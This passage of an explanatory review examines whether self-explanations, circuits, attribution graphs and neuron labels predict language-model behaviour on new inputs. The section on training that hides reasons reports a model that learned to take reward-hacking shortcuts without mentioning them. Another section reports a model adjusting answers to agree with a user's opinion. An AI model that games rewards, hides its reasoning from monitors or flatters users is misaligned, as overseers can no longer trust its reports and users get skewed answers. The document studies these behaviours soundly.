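People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. Unlike a heatmap, the reply can include a rule that covers other inputs. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to test free-form self-explanations by checking whether a model's other answers match what its explanations imply.

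### Precision and generality

In one case, researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. The same reason applies to pork belly, but GPT-4 answered no when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there.

For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write several related questions. Human readers then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, while "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks. A question is simulatable if the explanation implies an answer to it. The two scores are

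precision = share of simulatable questions on which the model gives the implied answer,

generality = 1 − average similarity between two simulatable questions.

"Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork", because it has implications for a wider variety of questions.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77%, and GPT-4's had a precision of 81% to 84%. On a second task, picking which of two replies people had preferred, precision was about 86% for GPT-3.5 and about 92% for GPT-4, with GPT-4 used in place of the human readers. It made little difference whether the model reasoned step by step before answering or explained the answer afterwards.

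These scores are less impressive than they look. Guessing would score 50%, and nobody made predictions without the explanations for comparison. The models answered about 76% of the original yes-or-no questions correctly, so a reader who ignored the explanations and gave the right answers might have done almost as well. Precision also counts only simulatable questions, meaning those on which the explanation has some bearing. Only 59% of the yes-or-no questions were simulatable, even though the language models that wrote them could see the explanation.

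But the explanations did influence the readers' predictions. When Chen and colleagues made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), so readers can't identify reliable explanations by how sensible they sound. Precision didn't correlate with generality either, so narrow explanations were no more reliable than broad ones.

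### Measuring the gain

Mayne and colleagues added the missing comparison, using newer models. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five language models then acted as predictors. Each predictor saw an input and the explained model's answer to it, then predicted that model's answer to a second input, once with the explanation and once without.

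The inputs were 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of people, such as heart patients or employees who might leave their jobs, and the seventh contains traffic dilemmas. In the six datasets of records, the second input in each pair was a real case that differed from the first in at most two features. For example, a model might judge one patient and then another who was older but otherwise the same.

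If predictors are already right 90% of the time, explanations can add at most 10 points. To allow for this, Mayne and colleagues divide the simulatability gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalized gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. The same nine-point rise from a starting accuracy of 0.90 would give a normalized gain of 0.09/0.10 = 0.90.

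On average, explanations from all 18 models helped predict the models' behaviour. The plain gain was 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalized gain was 11% to 37%. The average gain varied widely between tasks, from 6% for traffic dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. For some combinations of model and dataset, the gain was indistinguishable from zero, or the explanations made predictions worse. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

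No explanation could have closed the whole gap, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Even a predictor that knew each model's most likely answer to every question would have had a normalized gain of 78% for one Qwen model and 91% for one Gemma model. The actual gain was about 35% for both, so this randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

An explanation might help predict a model's behaviour simply because it makes a sensible case for the answer, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced normalized gains of 30% to 36%, depending on the family, and the replacements produced 28% to 33%. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne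 and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

In the same figures, roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap, so most of what the predictors learned was not specific to the model they were predicting. Some of it may still have been true of that model, since two models that give the same answer may well have similar reasons for it.

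### People gained less than language models did

All of those predictors were language models. Hong and Roth also tested people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). The 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

The participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their notes show how an explanation can mislead. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The participant's earlier guess, made without the explanation, had been right.

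Explanations helped two language models acting as judges far more, by about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger. Without explanations, the judges often predicted that the explained model would repeat its first answer. They did so less often with explanations, especially when the first answer had been wrong.

Part of this larger gain may come from the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, while the participants always had to choose. If declining counts as a miss, an explanation can raise a judge's score just by making it guess more often. The stronger judge also had less room to improve, because its predictions without explanations were already better.

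The judge's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time on two-choice questions. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with one another, but those readers only had to decide what an explanation implied, not predict what a model would do. Gains measured with language models may overstate what people would learn.

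### The choice of follow-up questions

Hong and Roth generated their follow-up questions in seven ways. In three, language models wrote the questions freely. The other four made controlled changes, such as replacing "car" with "sports car" or "all birds" with "some birds". The last column of the table shows the normalized gain calculated from the participants' results.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalized gain |
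|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −5% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 2% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0% |
| A premise reversed | 36% | 40% | 6% |
| A quantity word changed | 82% | 84% | 11% |
| A key term replaced | 76% | 80% | 17% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% | 25% |

Each row is based on 100 questions, so the differences between the gains are uncertain. The kinds of question clearly differed in difficulty. Accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82% across them, and none of the explanations changed accuracy by nearly that much.

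The follow-ups also help to explain why Mayne and colleagues found larger gains. A model that judges heart patients weighs the same few input features every time, so if it explains one diagnosis by the patient's chest pain, that explanation probably helps predict the next diagnosis too. But a small change to an open-ended question can bring in facts that the explanation didn't mention. One participant noted that GPT-4's explanation relied on all conditions being met, and had no idea what GPT-4 would answer once the follow-up changed one of them.

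Hong and Roth's June 2026 study, which tested attributions on pairs of questions about a passage, also tested self-explanations. Step-by-step reasoning about the first question increased exact predictions of the second answer by 18 to 24 points, more than any of the attributions did. Explanations written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points. This conflicts with the earlier results, in which the two kinds of self-explanation were about equally useful.

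The shared passage may be the reason. In one pair, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning already included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, so the predictor could tell that the question had no answer. Step-by-step reasoning tends to contain more facts about the passage than a short justification. These facts also help predict other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning added 24 points to predictions of its own answers and 18 to predictions of the other models' answers.

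What the predictor has seen besides the explanation matters as much as the follow-ups. In the ALMANACS experiments, self-explanations did not reliably help GPT-4 predict a model's answers, but GPT-4 had already seen ten of the model's answers to similar questions. The predictors in the main experiment of Mayne and colleagues had seen only one. The ALMANACS models were also much weaker, which may explain part of the difference. Still, improving on predictions made from one answer doesn't show that an explanation is more useful than running the model on a few more patients.

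### Explanations of longer outputs

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) breaks each explanation into separate points and checks how many appear in the model's next output, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. Precision, the share of points that appeared, was 81% to 89% for GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries and 51% to 59% for medical suggestions.

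The experiments suggest that models can describe a skill, such as summarizing, better than they can describe answers that depend on stored knowledge. A small detail can also change medical advice completely. Someone with chest pain during exercise might be advised to warm up properly, but if they mention a new high-caffeine supplement, the advice might be to stop taking it.

This study also had no comparison without explanations, which the news figures probably needed. The instructions called for abstract explanations that apply to any article, such as starting with the main decision or event. Almost any competent summary does this, so a reader could have predicted it without learning anything about the model. The medical figures have a different problem, because the software that split the explanations into points made mistakes in 43% of them.

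Limpijankit and colleagues also put the original explanation into the prompt for the new input, and precision rose to 100%. The model could follow the approach it had described. Normally, though, its explanation of one output plays no part in producing the next, so a self-explanation describes past behaviour even when it is worded like a policy.

### Training models to give predictive explanations

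Even if explanations don't guarantee how a model will behave, training might make them more accurate. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that another model could use to predict their answers to related questions. When the prediction was wrong, the model being trained rewrote its reasoning, up to ten times, until the prediction was right. Training then made the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

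Some of the related questions tested for planted hints. The original question might include a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the related question was the same one without the remark. To predict the second answer, the reader had to work out whether the hint had changed the first. Hase and Potts scored this by

√(recall × specificity),

where recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the reader catches and specificity is the share of other answers that the reader correctly passes over. On one dataset, training raised recall from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. With false alarms at exactly 3%, the score would rise from 0.34 to 0.92. The headline improvement was 35 points, and it ranged from 31 to 48 across four datasets.

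The other related questions were more general, such as asking which item is the least of something instead of the most. On these, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, this gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict, with or without the reasoning. On a fifth dataset, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy did not improve.

The 35 and the 2 are on different scales, but the gap between them is informative. With a planted hint, the experimenters know which influence to look for and the reasoning only has to mention it, whereas the answer to a general question can depend on anything the model takes into account. Hase and Potts also kept only the general questions on which the two models disagreed about the correct answer, so the reader couldn't succeed just by answering correctly. This made the test harder and more relevant to safety, because it focused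 on behaviour that would surprise the reader.

The hints still influenced the model's answers after training. One question asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, and included the user's opinion that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with the user and wrote that the offence was minor. After training, it still agreed, but wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it would adjust its response "to align with your perspective". A reader of the second explanation could predict how the model would answer if the user gave no opinion.

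The improvement carried over to new hints and new datasets, but not to every kind of influence. For hints against an answer instead of for one, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for ordinary hints. Neither training on hints nor training on general questions helped with the other. Even if a trained model's explanations reveal one kind of influence, they therefore may not reveal others.

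### When training hides the reasons

Training can also make reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results.

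During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the reasoning used words related to hacking, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

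If the signs of hacking track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 by the end, and the number it took without saying so roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its stated reasons would have thought the problem was shrinking.

This run and the experiments of Hase and Potts both applied training pressure to a model's reasoning, but they had opposite effects on what a reader could learn from that reasoning. A gain in simulatability therefore applies to a particular version of a model and may disappear with further training. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and leave open how their results apply to models that do.

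### From an average gain to a single case

Suppose explanations raise the accuracy of readers' predictions from 70% to 79%. In every hundred predictions, they might have corrected nine and spoiled none, or corrected 15 and spoiled six. The average gain is the same, but in the second case the explanations caused six of the readers' 21 mistakes.

Mayne and colleagues found that an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer about 15% of the time for the smallest Qwen model, and between 6% and 9% of the time for the larger and more recent models they list. One of these cases is the traffic dilemma in which GPT-5.2 stated a principle of inaction and then swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

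It is hard to tell in advance which explanations will mislead. Their plausibility is no guide, and participants in the January study became much more confident but hardly more accurate. The misleading cases also weren't concentrated where one might look first. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more common. When they predicted the return of breast cancer, explanations were most likely to mislead about changes in whether the patient had received radiation therapy, although the severity of the tumour had more influence on the models' answers. Mayne and colleagues did find that explanations tended to be more useful when the model reported higher confidence in its answer, but this average doesn't identify which individual explanations will mislead.

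An average gain also supports only a very loose bound on behaviour. If a reader predicts that every output from some source will be safe, and such predictions are right 79% of the time, up to 21% of the outputs could be unsafe. The limit from a thousand tests without a failure is 0.3%. Checking the predictions requires running the model on test inputs, and counting the failures in those runs would give a bound without any explanations.

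## Circuits tested on inputs they were not found on

Researchers usually find a circuit using one narrow set of prompts, and a circuit that describes the model well on those prompts may describe it badly on others. It might still be a better guide to the model's other outputs than a self-explanation, because researchers find it by experimenting on the computation itself. A self-explanation is the model's account in words, which can leave out whatever produced the answer.

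### How researchers find and score a circuit

One of the most studied circuits performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause.

They treat the model as a set of components, its MLP layers and attention heads, joined by edges. Attention heads are the separate units of an attention layer that move information from earlier words to later ones. An edge joins two components if one can take the other's output as input.

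Researchers use activation patching to find out which components matter. They run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, for example with different names, and save the internal values from both runs. Then they rerun one of the prompts, replacing one component's value with its value from the other prompt. If inserting a value from the altered prompt makes the original answer, "Mary", less likely, the model was relying on that component. If inserting a value from the original prompt into the altered run brings "Mary" back, that component is enough to restore the answer.

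Automated methods estimate the effect of every edge in this way, or with a faster approximation. As Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) explain in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, these methods average each edge's effect over a dataset. They then keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target score, generally at least 80%, on prompts held back for testing. The score is

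faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(baseline)) / (m(model) − m(baseline)).

Here m is the average logit difference, which in this example is the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John". To compute m(circuit), researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and for the baseline they ablate the circuit's components too. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the model on average, and 0 means it does no better than the baseline. Some researchers leave out the baseline and divide the circuit's logit difference by the model's.

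Averaging over prompts can hide large errors. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the model's logit difference is 3 on every prompt. A circuit with a difference of 7 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half also averages 3, so it gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1 even though it scores the wrong name higher half the time. The held-back prompts also usually follow the same template as the rest, so a high score on them is no evidence about other kinds of prompt. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) has one test for faithfulness under ablation and a separate test for whether a circuit found on one task still works on a related one.

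### A circuit that outscored its model

Wang and colleagues, who published the GPT-2 circuit in 2022, described it as an algorithm that finds all the names so far, removes any that appear twice, and outputs the remaining one. In the example, John appears twice, so it outputs Mary.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tried prompts on which this algorithm should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the last sentence, so both names appear twice and the algorithm has no name left to output. In another version, Mary appears three times and John twice. If the algorithm removes the most repeated name, it should answer John.

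The table shows the average logit differences on 200 prompts of each kind. A difference of d corresponds to odds of eᵈ to 1, so the model's 2.118 means odds of about 8.3 to 1 for Mary over John, or 89% to 11%.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Mary over John, model and circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 97% and 96% | 0.895 |
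| Mary appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 89% and 94% | 1.285 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 77% and 96% | 2.586 |

The algorithm implied that the model would fail on the new prompts, while running the circuit suggested hardly any change. Both predictions were wrong, because the model's preference for the right name weakened with each repetition of Mary but did not disappear. The circuit's faithfulness of 2.586 counts against it, since the circuit is supposed to match the model and instead outperformed it.

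The ablation itself caused the mismatch. One group of heads detects repeated names and signals a second group, which makes the final heads attend less to the repeated name. The final heads then copy the other name into the output. In the original prompts only John appears twice, so the edges that carry information from the second "John" to the detecting heads had a large effect. The corresponding edges from other words had little effect, so the researchers left them out.

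On the new prompts, replacing the values on the omitted edges with averages erases the information that Mary also appears more than once. The circuit can then detect only the repetition of John, so it suppresses John and outputs Mary. One of the suppressing heads splits its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but attends to John more than twice as much in the isolated circuit. The original prompts could not have revealed this problem because they repeat only one name.

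When Nainani and colleagues restored the 10 missing edges for the second "Mary", faithfulness on those prompts fell from 1.285 to 0.765. With 20 extra edges, faithfulness on the prompts with three mentions fell from 2.586 to 0.778. The repaired circuits use the same 26 components as the original. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well.

That is a fair conclusion about the components, but it is less encouraging for prediction. The researchers knew that edges were missing only because they had run the full model on the new prompts, and even the repaired circuits underestimated how strongly the model prefers the right name. They also found that the model does better when Mary comes before John, which the three-step algorithm gives no reason to expect. This is apparently because one head attends mostly to whichever name came first.

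### Failures on ordinary prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for failures on prompts from the original task, whereas Nainani and colleagues designed theirs to break the algorithm. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the values for ablation, giving a million pairs. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs, which is zero when the two assign the same probabilities.

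For the indirect object circuit, the average divergence was 5.2 and the largest was 14.6. One of the worst prompts was "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to". The model's top prediction was "Erica", but the circuit's was "them" with some of the ablation values. The circuit put "them" first in eight of the ten worst pairs. It put the right name first in the other two, which is hard to reconcile with their divergences of more than 13. The predictions are therefore more reliable evidence than the divergences.

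uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when a romantic object is involved. Six of the ten worst pairs do involve a kiss or a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball. In all ten, someone with a man's name gives something to someone with a woman's name, so gender may be part of the explanation.

The test was harsher than the tests researchers had used to find the circuit, because the ablation values could come from a prompt with a different place and object. On the original prompt pairs, which were more similar, the circuit did better on average, but its worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average.

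Another GPT-2 circuit did much better. It completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where the next number should be above 94. Even in the ten worst pairs, its top prediction matched the model's. A third circuit, which fills in descriptions of Python functions in a different small model, often predicted "file" only because that word was in the prompt that supplied the ablation values.

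The same paper calculates how many random pairs are needed to bound such mismatches. With 1,049 independent pairs, a researcher can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all pairs have a larger divergence than the sixth largest in the sample. This bounds mismatches, not the model's failures. The people in the indirect object prompts give one of only eight objects, so the bound does not cover prompts with other objects.

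### Transfer between versions of a task

Rai and colleagues ran the broadest test of transfer. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit on one version and tested it on another, then swapped the versions and repeated the test. They did this in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Pairs that transferred in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
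|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded, so assuming that a circuit would carry over to another version of its task would have been wrong more than a third of the time. That failure rate depends on which versions the researchers wrote. Some failures may also be small, because the researchers counted a transfer as a failure whenever the circuit scored lower than one found on the new version by more than sampling noise could explain.

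A circuit can be much less faithful on inputs it was not found on. In one task, the model reads which object is in each box and then has to name the object in one of them. For Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the text had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Faithfulness fell gradually as the tested position moved further from the one the circuit was found on. A researcher who knew this could reasonably expect a circuit for the third object to work for the fourth, but not for the eighth.

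When a circuit transfers to a new kind of prompt, this is evidence that it will predict the model's behaviour on more prompts of that kind about as accurately as it did in the test. Success also makes it more plausible that the circuit will work on a third kind of prompt, especially one that lies between the two tested. But computing faithfulness on any kind of prompt requires running the full model on it, so a transfer test cannot replace testing the model there.

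High faithfulness across a varied dataset doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of addition problems and questions about boxes. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, about as good as separate circuits for each task. Yet the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit consisted mostly of edges from these two circuits. Such a circuit can perform well on every kind of prompt in its dataset and still lack the edges needed for other kinds.

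A model can use different circuits for nearly identical prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each indirect object prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In the similarly small Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". So the task alone doesn't determine which prompts a model handles the same way.

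The GPT-2 groups share a head that copies the answer into the output, but the head receives different signals in each group. When the recipient is the second name, as in "Jack and Kelly", one of the signals marks the second item in a pair. When the recipient comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. These details are tentative because a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether the descriptions fit. Franco and colleagues also traced only prompts that the models answered correctly, which leaves out the failures that someone worried about safety would most want to predict.

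### When the choice of circuit matters

Two circuits can contain different edges and still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. They made four sets of prompts from words of different frequency, plus a control set that mixed them. In each of five Pythia models, they searched for a circuit three times on each set, which produced 75 circuits.

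The circuits were less specialised than they seemed. Circuits for different frequency bands contained different edges, and those for rare words were larger, but edges that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same band also returned different edges. If several routes through a network do the same job, a small difference in the data can determine which one the search keeps.

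Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations showed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. The tests can still miss very small effects. They also compare edges between components, not the signals that travel along them, and two prompts can use different signals on the same edges, as Franco and colleagues found with name order.

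The paper also notes that many studies, when scoring a circuit, keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges the search selected. A published list of edges can therefore be much less accurate by itself than its reported score.

The overlap in function is reassuring for prediction, because a researcher who found any one of the 75 circuits could probably have used it for words of other frequencies too. Rai and colleagues got a similar result. Their sequence task, which also involves copying, was the only one where every pair transferred in both directions. The ambiguity is more of a problem for someone who wants to say which edges the model needs, or to change its behaviour by removing them.

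Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that better searches would not remove the ambiguity. They trained networks so small that they could list and test every possible circuit. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units, many circuits reproduced the outputs perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations as a series of logical steps. Two different algorithms also passed a stricter test, which required that changing an intermediate step of the algorithm always have the same effect on the output as changing the matching values in the network. The networks acquired these rival circuits in training, whereas Hadad and colleagues designed their toy network to contain them.

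As in that toy network, every perfect circuit gives the right output when the inputs are 0 or 1. But rival explanations can disagree about other inputs. XOR has at least two natural formulas:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

We can extend both formulas to numbers between 0 and 1 by computing "x and y" as xy, "not x" as 1 − x, and "x or y" as x + y − xy. They still agree whenever A and B are 0 or 1. But if both inputs are 0.5, the first gives 0.5625 and the second gives 0.4375, which round to 1 and 0. No test on the original four pairs can show which formula, if either, predicts a network's output when both inputs are 0.5.

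Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations if they only want accurate predictions. This works for inputs on which the explanations agree, but when they disagree, at most one prediction can be right, and researchers need more evidence about the model to tell which.

### Simplified models on new kinds of input

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found this kind of disagreement between trained transformers and simplified versions of them. They trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one that is still open and match its type.

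They then simplified the part that decides where the network attends. One method kept only the dimensions that capture the most variation across 1,000 training sequences. With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. A researcher who relied on it would have expected the original to generalize worse than it did.

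Another simplification puts all the attention on the single highest-scoring bracket. This gave nearly the same results as the original network on unfamiliar patterns, but not on brackets nested more deeply than in training. On those, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified network did slightly better, so a researcher relying on the simplification would have overestimated the original. Both kinds of mistake can matter for safety, because underestimating a network hides an ability and overestimating it hides a failure.

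A simplification based on training data can discard a dimension that hardly varies in those data but that the network uses on new inputs. The method that concentrates attention on one bracket does not depend on the data, but it still failed on deeper nesting. Agreement on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence of agreement on new ones, however researchers simplify the network.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java, and the simplified versions matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap varied by type of prediction. It may be largest where the model has to use one piece of information precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller where several nearby clues support the same answer.

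### Graphs of single prompts

An attribution graph is a circuit for one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used one to trace the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes how to make these graphs. The researchers train a replacement for the model's MLP layers that uses features, which are often easier to interpret than the original units. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

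The replacement is far from exact. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next word or word fragment as the original on 50% of test prompts, though these left out the predictions the original was most confident about. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add correction terms for everything the replacement gets wrong and copy the attention patterns from the original.

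The corrected version reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, but only because of the corrections. Another prompt needs different corrections and different attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve closely near one point but less well further away.

The graph shows which features contributed to which others, and how strongly. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of its nodes while reducing the share of behaviour it explains by only 20%. Because the attention patterns are copies, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why.

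Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, so it is hard to interpret cases where they didn't find a mechanism. For example, they saw the model choose a rhyming word before it started writing a line in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the features may not have captured the planned word. For the same reason, they write that failing to find a problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

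To find out whether a mechanism operates on other prompts, researchers look for the same features and connections in the graphs for those prompts, as they did with Dallas and Oakland. This probably underestimates how general the mechanisms are, because one mechanism can appear as several similar features. But each new graph requires running the model on the new prompt, so the output is already known.

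In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can compute a model's output from an attribution graph without the original model, even for the prompt that the graph explains. The graph records how strongly one part influenced another, but not the rule that connects them. Suppose a Texas feature has an activity of 2 and adds 3 to the score for "Austin". The graph doesn't show whether an activity of 4 would add 6, or still add 3 because a later unit had reached its limit.

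Bushnaq and colleagues also consider when explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of the whole model. They imagine giving every training input its own made-up component, which reproduces the model's output on that input and does nothing on the others. Each explanation would match the model's output perfectly, but together they would form a lookup table, with no information about how the model handles a new input.

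To rule this out, they require that switching off any combination of the components that don't matter for an input leaves the output unchanged. If the model needs only the components S₁ for one input and only S₂ for another, its output on each input must stay about the same when S₁ and S₂ are both switched on. The made-up components would generally fail this test because they would interfere with one another. Explanations that pass it can be combined to cover more and more inputs.

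Bushnaq and colleagues divided a language model with 67 million parameters into components trained to meet this condition. They then searched automatically for combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal would change the output most. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so removing some of these combinations still changes the output a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues do not yet know how robust the components must be before explanations of single inputs can be combined.

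## Feature descriptions and activation-reading tools as predictors

An attribution graph shows which components contributed to one output. To predict another output from those components, a person also has to know what makes each of them active. Researchers usually describe this with a short label, such as "days of the week". Unlike a graph of one prompt, a label is a claim about every input, so it can be wrong about inputs its author never saw.

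### How a neuron gets its label

The units of an MLP layer are often called neurons, and each has an activation, a number that changes with every word or word fragment the model reads. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to automate the labelling of neurons. GPT-4 wrote a label for a neuron from texts marked with its activations, then predicted the neuron's activations on other texts from the label alone. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. This method applies the idea of simulatability to one part of a network.

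The project labelled about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Only about 1,700 labels scored 0.8 or more. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these labels more strictly. For each label, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

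On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that fitted its label, and the label fitted 50% of the phrases that made the neuron active. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The original score can miss such errors because it came from only ten texts, five that made the neuron especially active and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but this lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%.

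Some labels are also too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether a label like "pizza and related food items" includes lasagne.

Even an accurate label only predicts when a neuron is active, which may have little to do with the output. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If the neurons labelled "years" carry the year, giving them the values they had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind with numbers, verbs, times and places. Changing neurons chosen by their labels mostly had no more effect than changing neurons chosen at random, although labels about numbers did somewhat better. Changing neurons chosen by measuring their activity on the relevant words had far more effect, so the layers did contain the information,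 but the labels were a poor guide to where it was.

### Labels that fit only one kind of text

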